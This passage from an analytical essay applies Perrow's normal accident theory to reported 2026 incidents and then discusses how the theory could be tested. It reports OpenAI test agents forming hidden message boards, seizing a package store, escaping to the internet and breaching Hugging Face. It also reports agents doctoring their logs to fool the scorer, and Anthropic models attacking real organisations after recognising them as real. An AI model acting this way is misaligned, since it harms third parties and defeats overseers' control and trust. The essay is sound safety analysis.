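| 12–26 May | Left notes for one another in the package store, then used it to reach the internet | An internal team noticed some of this |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
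| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it went down | OpenAI discovered the takeover, rebuilt the store, blocked the route the agents had used and resumed testing |
| 8–10 July | Reached the internet by another route, set up a new message board and found login credentials for Hugging Face | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the attack |
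| 19–21 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own research systems | OpenAI stopped the tests, found the link to Hugging Face and disclosed it |

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, about 1,200 of which found the new message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the agents downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face, which later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

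Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. The company chose which dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They did not assess its safeguards. Their work is good evidence of what the agents did, but most of what is known about how OpenAI's staff handled the warnings comes from OpenAI.

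### Three organisations and an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which its models could have reached the internet. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, a model had broken into a real organisation. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests the same day and identified the incidents the next. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

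In each test, a model had to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that supplied the test environment.

Four of the six runs used a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Its written reasoning shows that it recognised the target as real, but it continued.

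In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Early in its reasoning, the model wrote that this would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.

An unreleased model carried out the remaining attack. It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it identified the target as real.

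### Did several failures combine?

Many failures contributed to the incident at Hugging Face. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the ExploitGym tasks, and ExploitGym's creators think that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks may be impossible. Agents given the unsolved tasks were the most likely to look for another way to get a passing score. Those tasks made up 22 per cent of the set but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The package store did not isolate its users from one another, and it had flaws that its developer did not know about. Hugging Face users had left working credentials on the public internet, and Hugging Face's own systems had weaknesses too.

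Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. They did not simply submit it, because the published paper on ExploitGym had led them to expect a scorer that would read their records and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. METR understands that OpenAI had not set up this check. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on a search for solutions. If METR is right, the agents' belief in a check that did not exist helped to cause the break-in, a connection at least as hard to anticipate as the one between a tanker's cargo and its engine room.

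OpenAI calls the incident a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". "Rare" is doubtful, because agents had been improvising message boards since May.

Most of Anthropic's incidents were simpler. Anthropic told a model to attack a company, and because the model had an open connection, it attacked a real one. This sequence is easy to follow for anyone who knows about the connection. By Perrow's definitions, five of the six runs led to component failure accidents.

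The malicious package is closer to a normal accident. One of the 15 systems belonged to a security company, whose scanner installs new packages to check them for malware. The scanner ran the model's code, which collected the company's credentials, and the model used these to get into more of the company's systems. The company became a victim because of its malware scanner, not because the model or anyone running the test had targeted the company.

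### Had anyone foreseen it?

OpenAI's responders had seen part of the agents' activity, and on 27 June they knew that agents were using the package store as a message board and as a way into the wider network. Eight days later they also knew that agents had taken control of the store. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise at that point how significant the communication between agents was.

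Perrow's point about hindsight, which he made about the warnings before Three Mile Island, is less convincing here. In that case, a valve had stuck at a different plant, Davis-Besse, eighteen months before the accident. OpenAI's warning came two weeks before the attack and concerned the same evaluation and the same store, and the company's staff had explained the alert correctly.

The scale was much harder to foresee. Hundreds of agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the rest. The repair in early July rebuilt the store and erased the agents' messages, but the research model had been in training while agents were using the store to communicate. OpenAI thinks that training reinforced the habit. A new board appeared about a day after testing resumed.

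In Anthropic's case, neither the company nor Irregular knew about the open internet connection. But this is an obvious thing to check before a hacking test, and Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand could have exposed the problem. Its instructions to the models made the problem worse by describing a barrier that was missing, which gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

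### Could operators follow events at the time?

OpenAI did not follow them. On 17 July, four days after its agents had lost access to Hugging Face, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Hugging Face had caught and contained the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and had reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The alert that led OpenAI to the source of the attack came two days later, from activity inside its own systems that had played no part in the attack. Staff made the connection when they found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

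The incident was hard to reconstruct even afterwards. METR had about 1,300 records of individual agents, most far too long for a person to read. The investigators gave much of the reading to other AI agents, which made mistakes that took time to spot. METR still does not know why a large share of the attacking agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. The attack may have slowed because of something nobody intended.

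However, a normal accident requires that operators could not follow events, and OpenAI might have been able to follow them with better monitoring. It has since extended a system that reads its models' written reasoning, and it estimates that this system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate was made in hindsight, and the decision on 27 June shows that people can receive an alert, understand it and let the run continue. But unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, OpenAI already had a suitable instrument, which it had used mainly on agents that wrote code for its own staff.

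Anthropic's incidents were easy to understand once somebody looked. They went unnoticed for up to three months, but the company found all of them within a day of starting its review.

### Did a lack of slack let it spread?

The agents at OpenAI were tightly coupled, because anything one of them posted was available to hundreds of others. On 11 July, after an agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, the share of agents on the board that had joined the attack rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. OpenAI received its alert on 19 July, and staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and credentials. OpenAI is now building a tool that can quickly halt evaluations across the company.

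In another respect, OpenAI had far more slack than the operators of a reactor, because its staff could stop the evaluation. If they had stopped ExploitGym on 27 June, they would have lost some research time. In a similar case, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) detected agents acting outside the limits of a test on 28 July and contained them within about an hour, according to OpenAI's (2026) statement on outside testing.

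The Hugging Face incident therefore has much of the structure of a normal accident, but not all of it. Several failures combined in ways that were partly unforeseen, and the agents' shared board spread each discovery quickly. But people had a clear warning and time to act on it. Perrow excluded *Challenger* and Bhopal because they involved large, avoidable mistakes, and he might well have excluded this incident for the same reason.

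### One contractor, three laboratories

Irregular also tested models for Anthropic's competitors. OpenAI said on 4 August that one of its models had broken into a real website during Irregular's tests, again because a fictional target shared its name with a real domain. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Meta's models also compromised an outside organisation while Irregular was testing them. Irregular said that this was not a "sandbox escape". According to CyberScoop, it explained that internet access had been "unintentionally made available". The Record notes that the company did not say how many incidents there were in total.

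This was a common-mode failure. Three competing laboratories had different models and staff, but their tests failed in a similar way because they depended on the same contractor. Anthropic says it uses outside testers partly for independent assessment. A tester may well be independent of the laboratory that hires it, but if several laboratories hire the same one, a fault in its work can affect all their tests.

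The attack on Hugging Face began in OpenAI's own test environment, so the shared contractor does not explain it. The common dependency in that attack was the package store.

AISI's case differed from the others because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. It identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the limits of the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another laboratory's models. In one of those two, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a login token that the other laboratory's agent had left in public. No serious harm seems to have followed, but agents from rival companies had affected each other without anyone planning it.

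### Error, management or misalignment?

Anthropic prefers a simpler explanation for its own incidents, which it calls "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. The evidence mostly supports this, but a configuration error does not explain why, when the models saw signs that their targets were real, the oldest carried on and the newest stopped. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison. Configuration explains much less about the Hugging Face incident, where the agents got out through flaws that the software's developer had not discovered.

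Others have blamed OpenAI's management. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". Barkett and colleagues cite the incident when discussing false assurance from past success. Weeks of strange but harmless behaviour might have made such behaviour seem acceptable, which would be normalization of deviance. However, OpenAI does not explain how the on-call staff reached their decision on 27 June.

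Poor management is a good explanation of that decision, but a weaker one of what happened in early July. Staff took the store offline, removed the credentials that agents had been sharing, blocked the flaw and reported it to the developer. This was a fairly competent response to a security breach, but it failed because the agents found another flaw.

A third explanation is misalignment, meaning that the models pursued goals their developers did not intend. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* calls the attack "what misalignment looks like". It quotes the reasoning of an agent that recognised the attack as outside its task but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI also describes the behaviour as misaligned and traces some of it to training. In one training task, an agent gained access to where the reference answer was stored, copied it and earned a reward. Probing of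 this kind became more common as training went on.

None of this requires the models to have meant any harm. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) says that the models at both companies seem to have stayed focused on finishing their tests.

The agents' behavior depended on their surroundings as well as their training. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. OpenAI calls such experiments preliminary and has a commercial interest in showing its products are safe. If the result holds up, the same model can be fairly safe in one system and dangerous in another, which is the sort of thing Perrow would have expected.

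In Perrow's theory, a configuration error or a bad decision can be one of the small failures that combine to produce an accident. Misalignment is harder to fit into the theory because a misaligned agent can cause the other failures itself.

### A valve does not look for a way out

A critic could say that the attack on Hugging Face was more like a burglary than a meltdown, and that a theory of reactor accidents is therefore the wrong one to explain it. When OpenAI blocked one route out of its sandbox, the agents found another within days, whereas the relief valve at Three Mile Island only stuck open.

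The difference affects how likely an accident is. Downer's explanation of normal accidents relies on faults coinciding by chance. Suppose three barriers protect a system, and a random fault has a 1 in 100 chance of getting past each. It will get past all three at once about one time in a million. An agent with the same chance at each attempt, but which can keep trying and keeps its progress when it fails, will need about 100 attempts per barrier, or 300 in all. OpenAI's agents could succeed in fewer attempts because they told each other what had worked.

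The agents also interfered with records that people might have used to understand them. METR found at least 96 records, about 7 per cent of those it examined, in which an agent had made its log misrepresent its actions. These were small experiments, and the agents' reasoning was about deceiving the automatic scorer, not people. Still, this differs from Three Mile Island, where the valve light was misleading but no part of the reactor was working to make it so.

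This objection is weaker for Anthropic's incidents, where the models used a connection that was already open, but those incidents also resemble normal accidents the least.

A defender of Perrow can reply that goal-seeking parts make a system more complex in his sense, because they can create connections beyond the ones its designers built and can list. OpenAI had built a store for software packages, for example, and agents used it to communicate. It also seems that no one planned the attack from the start. The main message board began with one agent asking for help with an impossible task, and the attack grew out of the joint projects that followed.

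Perrow's systems also had goal-seeking parts, since they included human operators. An agent can cause harm without being hostile. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that a system may select whatever actions make it more likely to complete a task, depending on its objective and limits.

The comparison with operators has a limit, however. Those at Three Mile Island were trying to protect the plant and would presumably have restored the water if they had known the core was running dry. Many of OpenAI's agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and joined in anyway, so better information about the rules would not have been enough to stop them.

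The reply also includes two important concessions. The first is that this kind of accident was foreseeable, even if its details were not. A company that puts persistent agents with hacking skills behind a barrier, and gives some of them impossible tasks, should expect them to look for a way out even if it cannot predict the route. Security engineers plan for human intruders in this way. OpenAI now advises organisations to assume that groups of agents may find any gap in their defences.

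The other concession is that when agents assemble a combination of faults by searching for it, changing what they search for can remove many combinations at once. A relief valve that closed properly would have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island, but Perrow put little faith in better parts because countless other combinations of faults would have remained possible. If OpenAI's agents had reliably stopped at the limits of their task, the flaws in the package store and the exposed credentials would still have been there, but no agent would have combined them.

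## Are the theory's terms clear enough to test?

Whether the attack on Hugging Face was a normal accident depends partly on how much weight one gives the alert that OpenAI's staff understood and set aside in June. Perrow's definition gives no rule for deciding this. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, who knew industrial accidents in technical detail, thought the theory had serious gaps of this kind. *Safety and accident analysis* (2019) praises his book on the 1998 explosion at the Longford gas plant in Australia.

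Hopkins (1999), in *The limits of normal accident theory*, argues that the theory's concepts are so ill-defined that it is unclear which accidents it covers. Hopkins also argues that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, appears to be wrong in some crucial respects, and is of very limited use to policymakers, and that attempts to expand it have produced a different theory.

### A small class with uncertain edges

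Perrow agreed that most accidents were component failures. *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* counts the Santa Barbara oil spill, the toxic waste at Love Canal and the dioxin release at Seveso, Italy, as component failures. At Seveso, a chemical reactor exploded on a weekend while unattended, and a safety device protected the plant by sending the poison up a stack, and it drifted over the town. The company already knew about the dioxin and had been paying neighbours for their dead farm animals.

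A theory that covers few accidents can still matter if those few include some of the worst. But a small class of accidents is hard to study, and one doubtful case can change the overall findings. The objection about definitions is therefore the most serious of the five for anyone who wants to test the theory.

Perrow's main example of a complex interaction was the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, a tanker whose leaking cargo reached its engine room. Yet his chart places marine transport among the linear systems, with dams and railways. He explained this by saying that complexity is a matter of degree, so even the most linear system has a few complex interactions. This is sensible as a description, but it also means that neither a system accident in a linear system nor a long safe record in a complex one contradicts the theory.

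Coupling has a similar problem. Perrow explained the missed job interview by saying that the system was "more tightly coupled than we had realized". If people discover how tightly a system is coupled only when it fails, they will tend to rate its coupling as tighter after a failure than they would have before. Leveson and colleagues quote a note which suggests that Perrow may have done this himself. If he based his chart on how often systems fail, it cannot be evidence that the systems in one corner fail more often.

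Even the meaning of "failure" is unclear. In 1994 two American fighter jets shot down two helicopters on a peacekeeping mission over northern Iraq. The helicopters were on an announced flight in clear weather, and a radar aircraft was overhead, but its crew said they knew of no friendly helicopters in the area. Scott Snook, of the West Point military academy, called this a normal accident without any failures. Over three years of safe daily flights, each group had made small practical departures from the written procedures, and that day they happened to combine. Perrow welcomed the analysis in his 1999 afterword, although his own definition requires several failures to interact. If harmless shortcuts count as failures, every organisation has many, as Perrow more or less acknowledged when he wrote that organisations probably could not function without them.

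### Wrong, replaced or useless?

Perrow made some claims specific enough for evidence to contradict. One was that a single organisation could hardly combine central and local control. His own book describes operators at chemical plants who overrode the automatic central system and shut down affected parts of the plant by hand. He expected combining central and local control there to be expensive and a constant struggle, but admitted that he did not know the industry well enough to say so.

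Hopkins's complaint about replacement is about how the theory changed in the 1990s. In his afterword, Perrow praised Sagan for adding two ideas from organisational sociology. One is that groups inside an organisation use it for their own ends, which may not include safety. The other is the "garbage can" model, in which goals are unclear, people misunderstand what they have learned, and chance plays a large part in decisions. Perrow wrote that he should have emphasised this kind of uncertainty more.

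The trouble is that every organisation has groups with their own interests, including those with simple and forgiving technology. If interests and confusion explain accidents, complexity and coupling may have nothing left to explain. A defender of Perrow can answer that the ideas cover different steps. Interests explain why small faults accumulate and nobody fixes them, and structure explains why the faults then combine and spread. I find no contradiction in that answer, but

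 it needs evidence that the same amount of neglect does more harm in a complex, tightly coupled system than in a simple, loose one.

The objection about policy has some force for an existing reactor, because its owner can do little with advice to redesign it or shut it down, but less for AI agents, because a company can change their permissions in an afternoon. In *Issues in safety science*, Hopkins also described two other popular approaches as problematic, so the objection was not a defence of a rival school. Those approaches were the theory of high reliability organisations and resilience engineering, which studies how people keep systems working when conditions change.

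### Was Three Mile Island a normal accident?

Two years after his first paper, Hopkins (2001) returned to Three Mile Island, the accident on which Perrow had built the theory. *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* argued that it was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense, and that management failures, particularly failures to pass on information, readily explained it. The strongest evidence for this view is the Babcock & Wilcox memo, which reached the plants only after the accident. A book from the National Academies attributes the accident to a mix of machinery that was hard to handle, poorly trained or incompetent operators, and a regulatory process that let management neglect its own responsibilities.

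Hopkins also thought that Perrow proposed his theory because he wanted to shift blame away from the operators, and that the management explanation did this equally well. That removes one attraction of the theory, but Perrow's motive doesn't affect whether it is true.

Perrow had already given his main reply in 1981, when he argued that people can identify the warning that mattered only in hindsight. This reply makes the theory too hard to refute, because almost any accident has a warning somewhere in its past, and a defender can nearly always say that nobody could have recognised it. Hopkins's alternative, the management explanation, has the same weakness. He argues for it by pointing out that it fits a wide variety of disasters, but after almost any disaster an investigator can find somebody who knew something and did not pass it on. To show that poor communication causes accidents, researchers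 would have to compare organisations that had accidents with similar ones that did not.

### Chernobyl, Bhopal and *Challenger*

Other people have applied the label "normal accident" much more freely than Perrow did. An early review in a Columbia University journal opened with the gas leak at Bhopal. When the second edition came out, *Technology Review* (2000) wrote that Bhopal, Chernobyl, *Challenger* and the *Exxon Valdez* had borne out his warnings "perfectly". Perrow applied his definition strictly and counted none of the four as normal accidents.

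In his afterword, Perrow was especially firm in criticising Vaughan's account of the *Challenger* launch decision. He thought it played down the corruption of NASA's safety culture and the power that managers used against the engineers that night. The engineers had raised their voices and pounded tables, and were told to take off their engineering hats and put on their managerial ones. "We miss a great deal when we substitute culture for power", he concluded.

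Perrow deserves credit for not claiming Chernobyl, Bhopal and *Challenger* as confirmation of his theory, but his verdicts show that the result of a test depends on how disasters are counted. His chart places nuclear plants, chemical plants and space missions among the systems most prone to normal accidents. A test that counts every disaster in those systems would therefore record three successes, while one that applies his definition of a normal accident would record none.

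The definition of a normal accident depends on how badly people behaved as well as on how the system was built, and Perrow never said how bad a mistake must be before it disqualifies an accident. The *Challenger* engineers warned the people preparing the launch directly, the night before. The Babcock & Wilcox memo was just as specific, but it never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. The difference is real, but a reasonable person could still think that the manufacturer's failure to warn them was a large and avoidable mistake. If it was, the theory loses Three Mile Island, its main example. OpenAI's decision to let ExploitGym run after the alert of 27 June is at least as hard to classify.

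### Measuring refineries

The simplest way to answer the complaint that the theory's terms are vague is to measure what they describe. In *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), Frederick Wolf noted that there had been "very few tests" of the theory since 1984 and set out to provide one.

Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, studied 70 American oil refineries from 1993 to 1997. He tested whether interactive complexity and a refinery's resources predicted how often it accidentally released hazardous substances. He linked resources to coupling because a plant that is short of resources has less slack. The relationship between resources and releases was statistically significant (p = 0.01), meaning that if the two were unrelated, a relationship at least this strong would appear in only about one in a hundred such samples.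 Wolf suggested that tight coupling may come from managers' budget decisions as well as from the manufacturing process.

This was a clear advance on placing systems by judgement. It also counted releases at many refineries, including those that never had a famous disaster. But the paper's title claims more than the result can show, because Hopkins could have predicted the same result. A refinery that is short of money may have less slack, but it may also put off maintenance, train people badly and ignore complaints.

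Using releases as the outcome is also a problem, because a release can come from a corroded pipe that leaks as an engineer would expect or from a strange combination of faults that nobody understands. Perrow's theory is about the second kind. If most of the releases were ordinary leaks, the study provides evidence about the reliability of refineries in general but little about normal accidents.

Age may also be hard to separate from complexity. Perrow's afterword discusses an earlier version of the refinery research and quotes a finding that the largest and most complex refineries in the sample were also the oldest, at 70 years. Generations of engineers had added, linked and replaced processes until nobody working there could remember why everything was as it was. This is a convincing account of how complexity grows, and it will be familiar to people who have worked on old software. But old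 equipment also wears out, and a large refinery has more pipes that can leak, so these refineries could have more accidents for reasons other than complexity.

### Scoring an AI agent

Williams and Yampolskiy turned Perrow's chart into a scoring scheme for AI. The user first lists the "targets" the AI can affect, such as a valve, a bank account or a stream of social media posts. For each target, the user estimates the worst damage a hostile person could do by taking control of the AI. The user also records how long the AI's output takes to have an effect, how easily people can see what is happening, how often they look, and how easily they can correct a fault.

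The user then rates coupling and interaction, and reads the risk of a system accident from a table.

| Coupling | Linear interaction | Moderate interaction | Complex interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium | High | Catastrophic |
| Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Low | Low | Low | Medium |

Another table uses the energy in the system and the "knowledge gap" to estimate how much harm an accident could do and how far away its victims could be. The knowledge gap is large when people use a technology widely before they understand it well.

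| Energy | Low knowledge gap | Medium knowledge gap | High knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High harm, reaching bystanders | High harm, reaching bystanders | Catastrophic harm, reaching future generations |
| Medium | Medium harm, reaching bystanders | Medium harm, reaching bystanders | High harm, reaching future generations |
| Low | Low harm, reaching users and other staff | Low harm, reaching users and other staff | Medium harm, reaching future generations |

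Suppose two people use the scheme to score the ticket company's coding agent. One takes the website's code as the target. Edits stay in a separate copy until a developer has read them, so she rates the coupling as medium. Developers can usually work out what a change will do, so she rates the interaction as moderate. In the table, these two ratings give a medium risk, the same as Williams and Yampolskiy give to a Roomba robot vacuum's movements.

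Her colleague takes the live database as the target. The website uses every change immediately, so he rates the coupling high. A renamed column can look like a fault in another team's payment code, so he rates the interaction complex. The table then gives a catastrophic risk for the same agent on the same day.

Williams and Yampolskiy expected some of these problems. They describe judging coupling as "nebulous" and the line between linear and complex as "ultimately subjective", because a process that confuses a beginner may look simple to an expert. They advise users to repeat the analysis for several targets, and would probably want each score recorded. This is good advice for an engineer looking for dangers, but it is less helpful in a test, which needs one score for each system. The paper also describes a scale of one to five for both properties but doesn't explain how to convert it into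 the three levels in the table.

A harder problem is that a score made in advance is most likely to miss the interactions that matter most. Nobody at the ticket company would have listed the live database as a target, because they thought the agent could reach only the test database. The correct score depended on a password that a colleague had left in the wrong file, and forgotten connections like this are what interactive complexity means.

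### Low energy, high stakes

Williams and Yampolskiy class computers as low-energy systems, along with household appliances and battery-operated devices. Their table then limits the harm to medium, however poorly people understand the technology. Energy was a natural measure for the industries Perrow studied, because a reactor or a chemical plant does much of its damage by releasing heat, pressure or poison. Software does its damage mostly by changing what other things do. The flash crash involved hardly any energy, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face needed only credentials and time.

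The scheme can handle some of these cases, because a user who lists a chemical plant as the target can rate the plant's energy instead of the computer's. But the paper's own examples show the limits of this approach. Williams and Yampolskiy estimate that HAL 9000, the fictional computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, could kill four people and cost $10 billion through its control of life support, yet its potential harm is low in the energy table. They give Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that produced hate speech on Twitter in 2016, a catastrophic risk of a system accident and a low potential for harm, but a few lines later they call its damage potential high.

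A replacement for energy would have to measure how much money the system can move, how many people's records it can read or delete, and which physical equipment it can control. It would also have to allow for agents that find new targets. For example, nobody at OpenAI would have listed Hugging Face's servers as reachable from a test that was supposed to run in isolation.

Williams and Yampolskiy have a separate set of ratings that suits this case better. They grade an AI system from 0 to 3 on its autonomy, the complexity of its goals, its potential to escape and how human it seems. A system that deliberately tries to hack its environment reaches level 2 for escape potential, where they recommend standard cybersecurity measures, as if the AI were a weak human adversary. This would have been useful advice for ExploitGym, if perhaps too mild, but it comes from AI safety research and draws little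 on Perrow's two properties.

### What would a fair test need?

Researchers would first have to choose which unit to score for complexity and coupling. Perrow's chart classes research and development firms, like universities, as complex but loosely coupled, and a frontier laboratory is such a firm. But in ExploitGym, one evaluation inside such a firm, the agents were tightly coupled through a single package store. A sensible unit would be one deployment, meaning an agent with its tools, permissions, shared services and human supervisors.

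The raters should then score each deployment before anything goes wrong, and seal the scores. Since they cannot see hidden interactions, they should count visible features that Perrow associated with complexity, such as components with several functions, indirect readings and feedback loops. For coupling, they could record how many minutes pass between an action and its effect, and whether anyone can intervene in that time. They would need to repeat the scoring at fixed dates, because the system changes when, for example, a developer turns off approval requests.

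At least two people should score every deployment separately. Suppose two scorers each sort 100 deployments into 50 dangerous and 50 ordinary ones. They would agree on about 50 by chance. If they agree on 70, Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.4, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Low agreement would be an important finding, because it would confirm Hopkins's complaint about the definitions.

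People who do not know the scores should classify the accidents, and they should not rely only on reports by those who might be liable. Perrow learned this from one of his students, Leo Tasca, who compared official American reports on four ship collisions with the evidence from court cases. In each case, the official report had left out or ignored the factors that would have made the shipowner liable. Perrow had used one of the four collisions in his book. Most of what outsiders know about the AI incidents of 2026 comes from the companies whose models caused them. Accidents at contractors have to count too. Perrow noted that chemical companies claimed very low accident rates for their own employees while contractors' workers did the riskiest jobs.

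The test also needs a count of system-hours, the total time that deployments of each kind have been running. Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed 92 incidents in a public database and found some malicious intent in only eight, but a list of incidents does not give an accident rate without system-hours. If one kind of system has six accidents in three million hours and another has two in 200,000 hours, the second has fewer accidents but five times the rate.

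Measuring the rate of rare accidents takes many hours of operation. If the true rate were one per million hours, three million hours would still pass without an accident about 5 per cent of the time. A hundred nuclear reactors running continuously would take almost three and a half years to reach that total, whereas 10,000 agents running eight hours a day would take 38 days. AI may therefore be one of the easier technologies to test the theory on. This comparison somewhat overstates AI's advantage, because agents built on the same model can all fail together, so 10,000 copies do not provide 10,000 independent trials.

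Finally, researchers must say beforehand which results would count against Perrow's claim that complexity and tight coupling are dangerous in combination. The table shows three patterns that a study might find, using invented rates of normal accidents per million system-hours.

| Kind of system | The combination is dangerous | Each property adds risk separately | Structure makes no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
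| Linear and loose | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Complex and loose | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Linear and tight | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Complex and tight | 6 | 5 | 2 |

The left-hand pattern would support Perrow. In the middle pattern, complexity and tight coupling each add two accidents, and their combination adds none beyond those four. That would count against his claim about the combination, though engineers would still have good reason to reduce both. The right-hand pattern would count against the whole theory if it held over enough hours of operation. None of these results would show whether an accident is inevitable. The comparison of safety policies that Barkett and colleagues suggested could not replace this test, because it would test whether companies are learning, not whether structure causes accidents.

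Management could still produce the left-hand pattern, as it could have at the refineries, if careless companies also build complex and tightly coupled systems. AI companies could avoid this problem with an experiment that refinery owners could not run. One company could take 1,000 similar deployments and randomly choose half of them to have a ten-minute delay before any irreversible command. Both halves would have the same managers, budget and model, and would differ only in their coupling. If the half without the delay had no more normal accidents than the other half after several million hours, Hopkins would have a much stronger case than he could make from Three Mile Island.

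## Does the theory show that an AI accident is inevitable?

Even if a fair test supported Perrow's theory, it would show only that complex, tightly coupled systems have more accidents than others. Several writers on AI go further and call an accident inevitable. Leveson and colleagues criticise the long debate over whether accidents are inevitable, partly because its key concepts are ambiguous. The word "inevitable" is also ambiguous, because people use it to make three different claims.

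People who call an accident inevitable may mean that it is certain if the system runs forever, that it is likely within the system's working life, or that nobody knows how to prevent it. One of these claims can be true without the others. A bakery that stayed open forever would almost certainly burn down one day, but it probably won't burn down before the baker retires, and cheap precautions prevent most fires.

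Downer quotes Perrow as writing in 1982 that a normal accident "cannot be prevented". According to *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009), a reply to one of his later commentaries, Perrow still thought such accidents inevitable however carefully an organisation follows high reliability practices. But his advice to abandon nuclear power is justified only if an accident is also likely within the plants' working lives. An accident expected once in 100,000 years would be a poor reason to close a plant that will run for forty years.

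Maas wants regulators to treat normal accidents in AI "not as a possibility, but as an inevitability", and says areas such as liability and disaster insurance will have to adapt. His argument requires only that accidents be likely while the rules are in force, not that they be impossible to prevent. He is more cautious about whether they can be prevented. He thinks engineers cannot design the risk out without giving up many of the technology's benefits, but he suggests several ways to reduce it.

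Bianchi and colleagues write that major accidents are nearly unavoidable in complex, tightly coupled systems "if they are run long enough". Taken literally, this claim sets no time limit. It is the easiest of the three to defend, but it is also true of the bakery, so it doesn't depend on complexity or coupling. To justify their call for better regulation now, they need the stronger claim that an accident is likely fairly soon.

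### How small risks add up

Suppose that each run of an AI agent has the same chance *p* of causing an accident, and that the runs are independent. One run is safe with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* runs are all safe with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one accident is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is one in a million and the agent runs a million times, the chance of at least one accident is about 63 per cent. The average number of accidents is one, but some companies in this position would have two or three and others would have none. After three million runs the chance is about 95 per cent, and it approaches 100 per cent as the runs continue, provided *p* stays fixed above zero.

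How long this takes depends on how much people use the system. A company that runs its agent 1,000 times a day would need almost three years to reach a million runs, but a popular product might reach that number in a day. An accident that is certain in unlimited time is then also likely within the popular product's working life. Bianchi and colleagues add that a faster model makes more errors in the same time if its error rate stays constant.

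The assumption of independence matters too. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model has a hidden fault that causes an accident once in every 1,000 runs, and that without this fault it causes none. The average risk per run is still one in a million, but the chance of any accident in a million runs is only about 0.1 per cent. If the fault exists, there will be about 1,000 accidents in those runs unless somebody stops the agent. A company that knows only its average risk cannot tell whether accidents are independent between runs or depend on a shared fault like this one.

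The same arithmetic applies to Downer's explanation of normal accidents. If a billion combinations of small faults occur independently, each with a one-in-a-billion chance in a given year, the chance that at least one occurs is again about 63 per cent. If each has a one-in-a-trillion chance, the figure is 0.1 per cent. Perrow gave good reasons to think that complex systems have many dangerous combinations, but he did not show how many there are or how likely each one is. Without those numbers, we cannot use his theory to estimate whether to expect an accident in ten years or ten thousand.

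### What if people learn?

A fixed risk is also a pessimistic assumption, because people repair faults and change procedures. Suppose that the risk falls with every run. Number the runs from 2, to avoid starting with a certain accident, and let run *k* have a risk of 1/*k*. Run 2 is then safe with probability 1/2, run 3 with probability 2/3, and so on. The chance that every run up to run *n* is safe is:

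1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (n − 1)/n = 1/n

Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves only 1/*n*. This shrinks towards zero as the runs continue, so an accident is certain to happen eventually, even though each run is safer than the one before.

Now let the risk fall faster, so that run *k* has a risk of 1/*k*². The chance that run *k* is safe is 1 − 1/*k*², which equals (*k* − 1)(*k* + 1)/*k*². Most of the terms cancel again, and the chance that every run up to run *n* is safe is:

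(n + 1)/(2n)

The chance of avoiding an accident falls towards one half as the number of runs grows, but never goes below it. Over infinitely many runs, the chance of an accident is therefore exactly one half, even though every run carries some risk.

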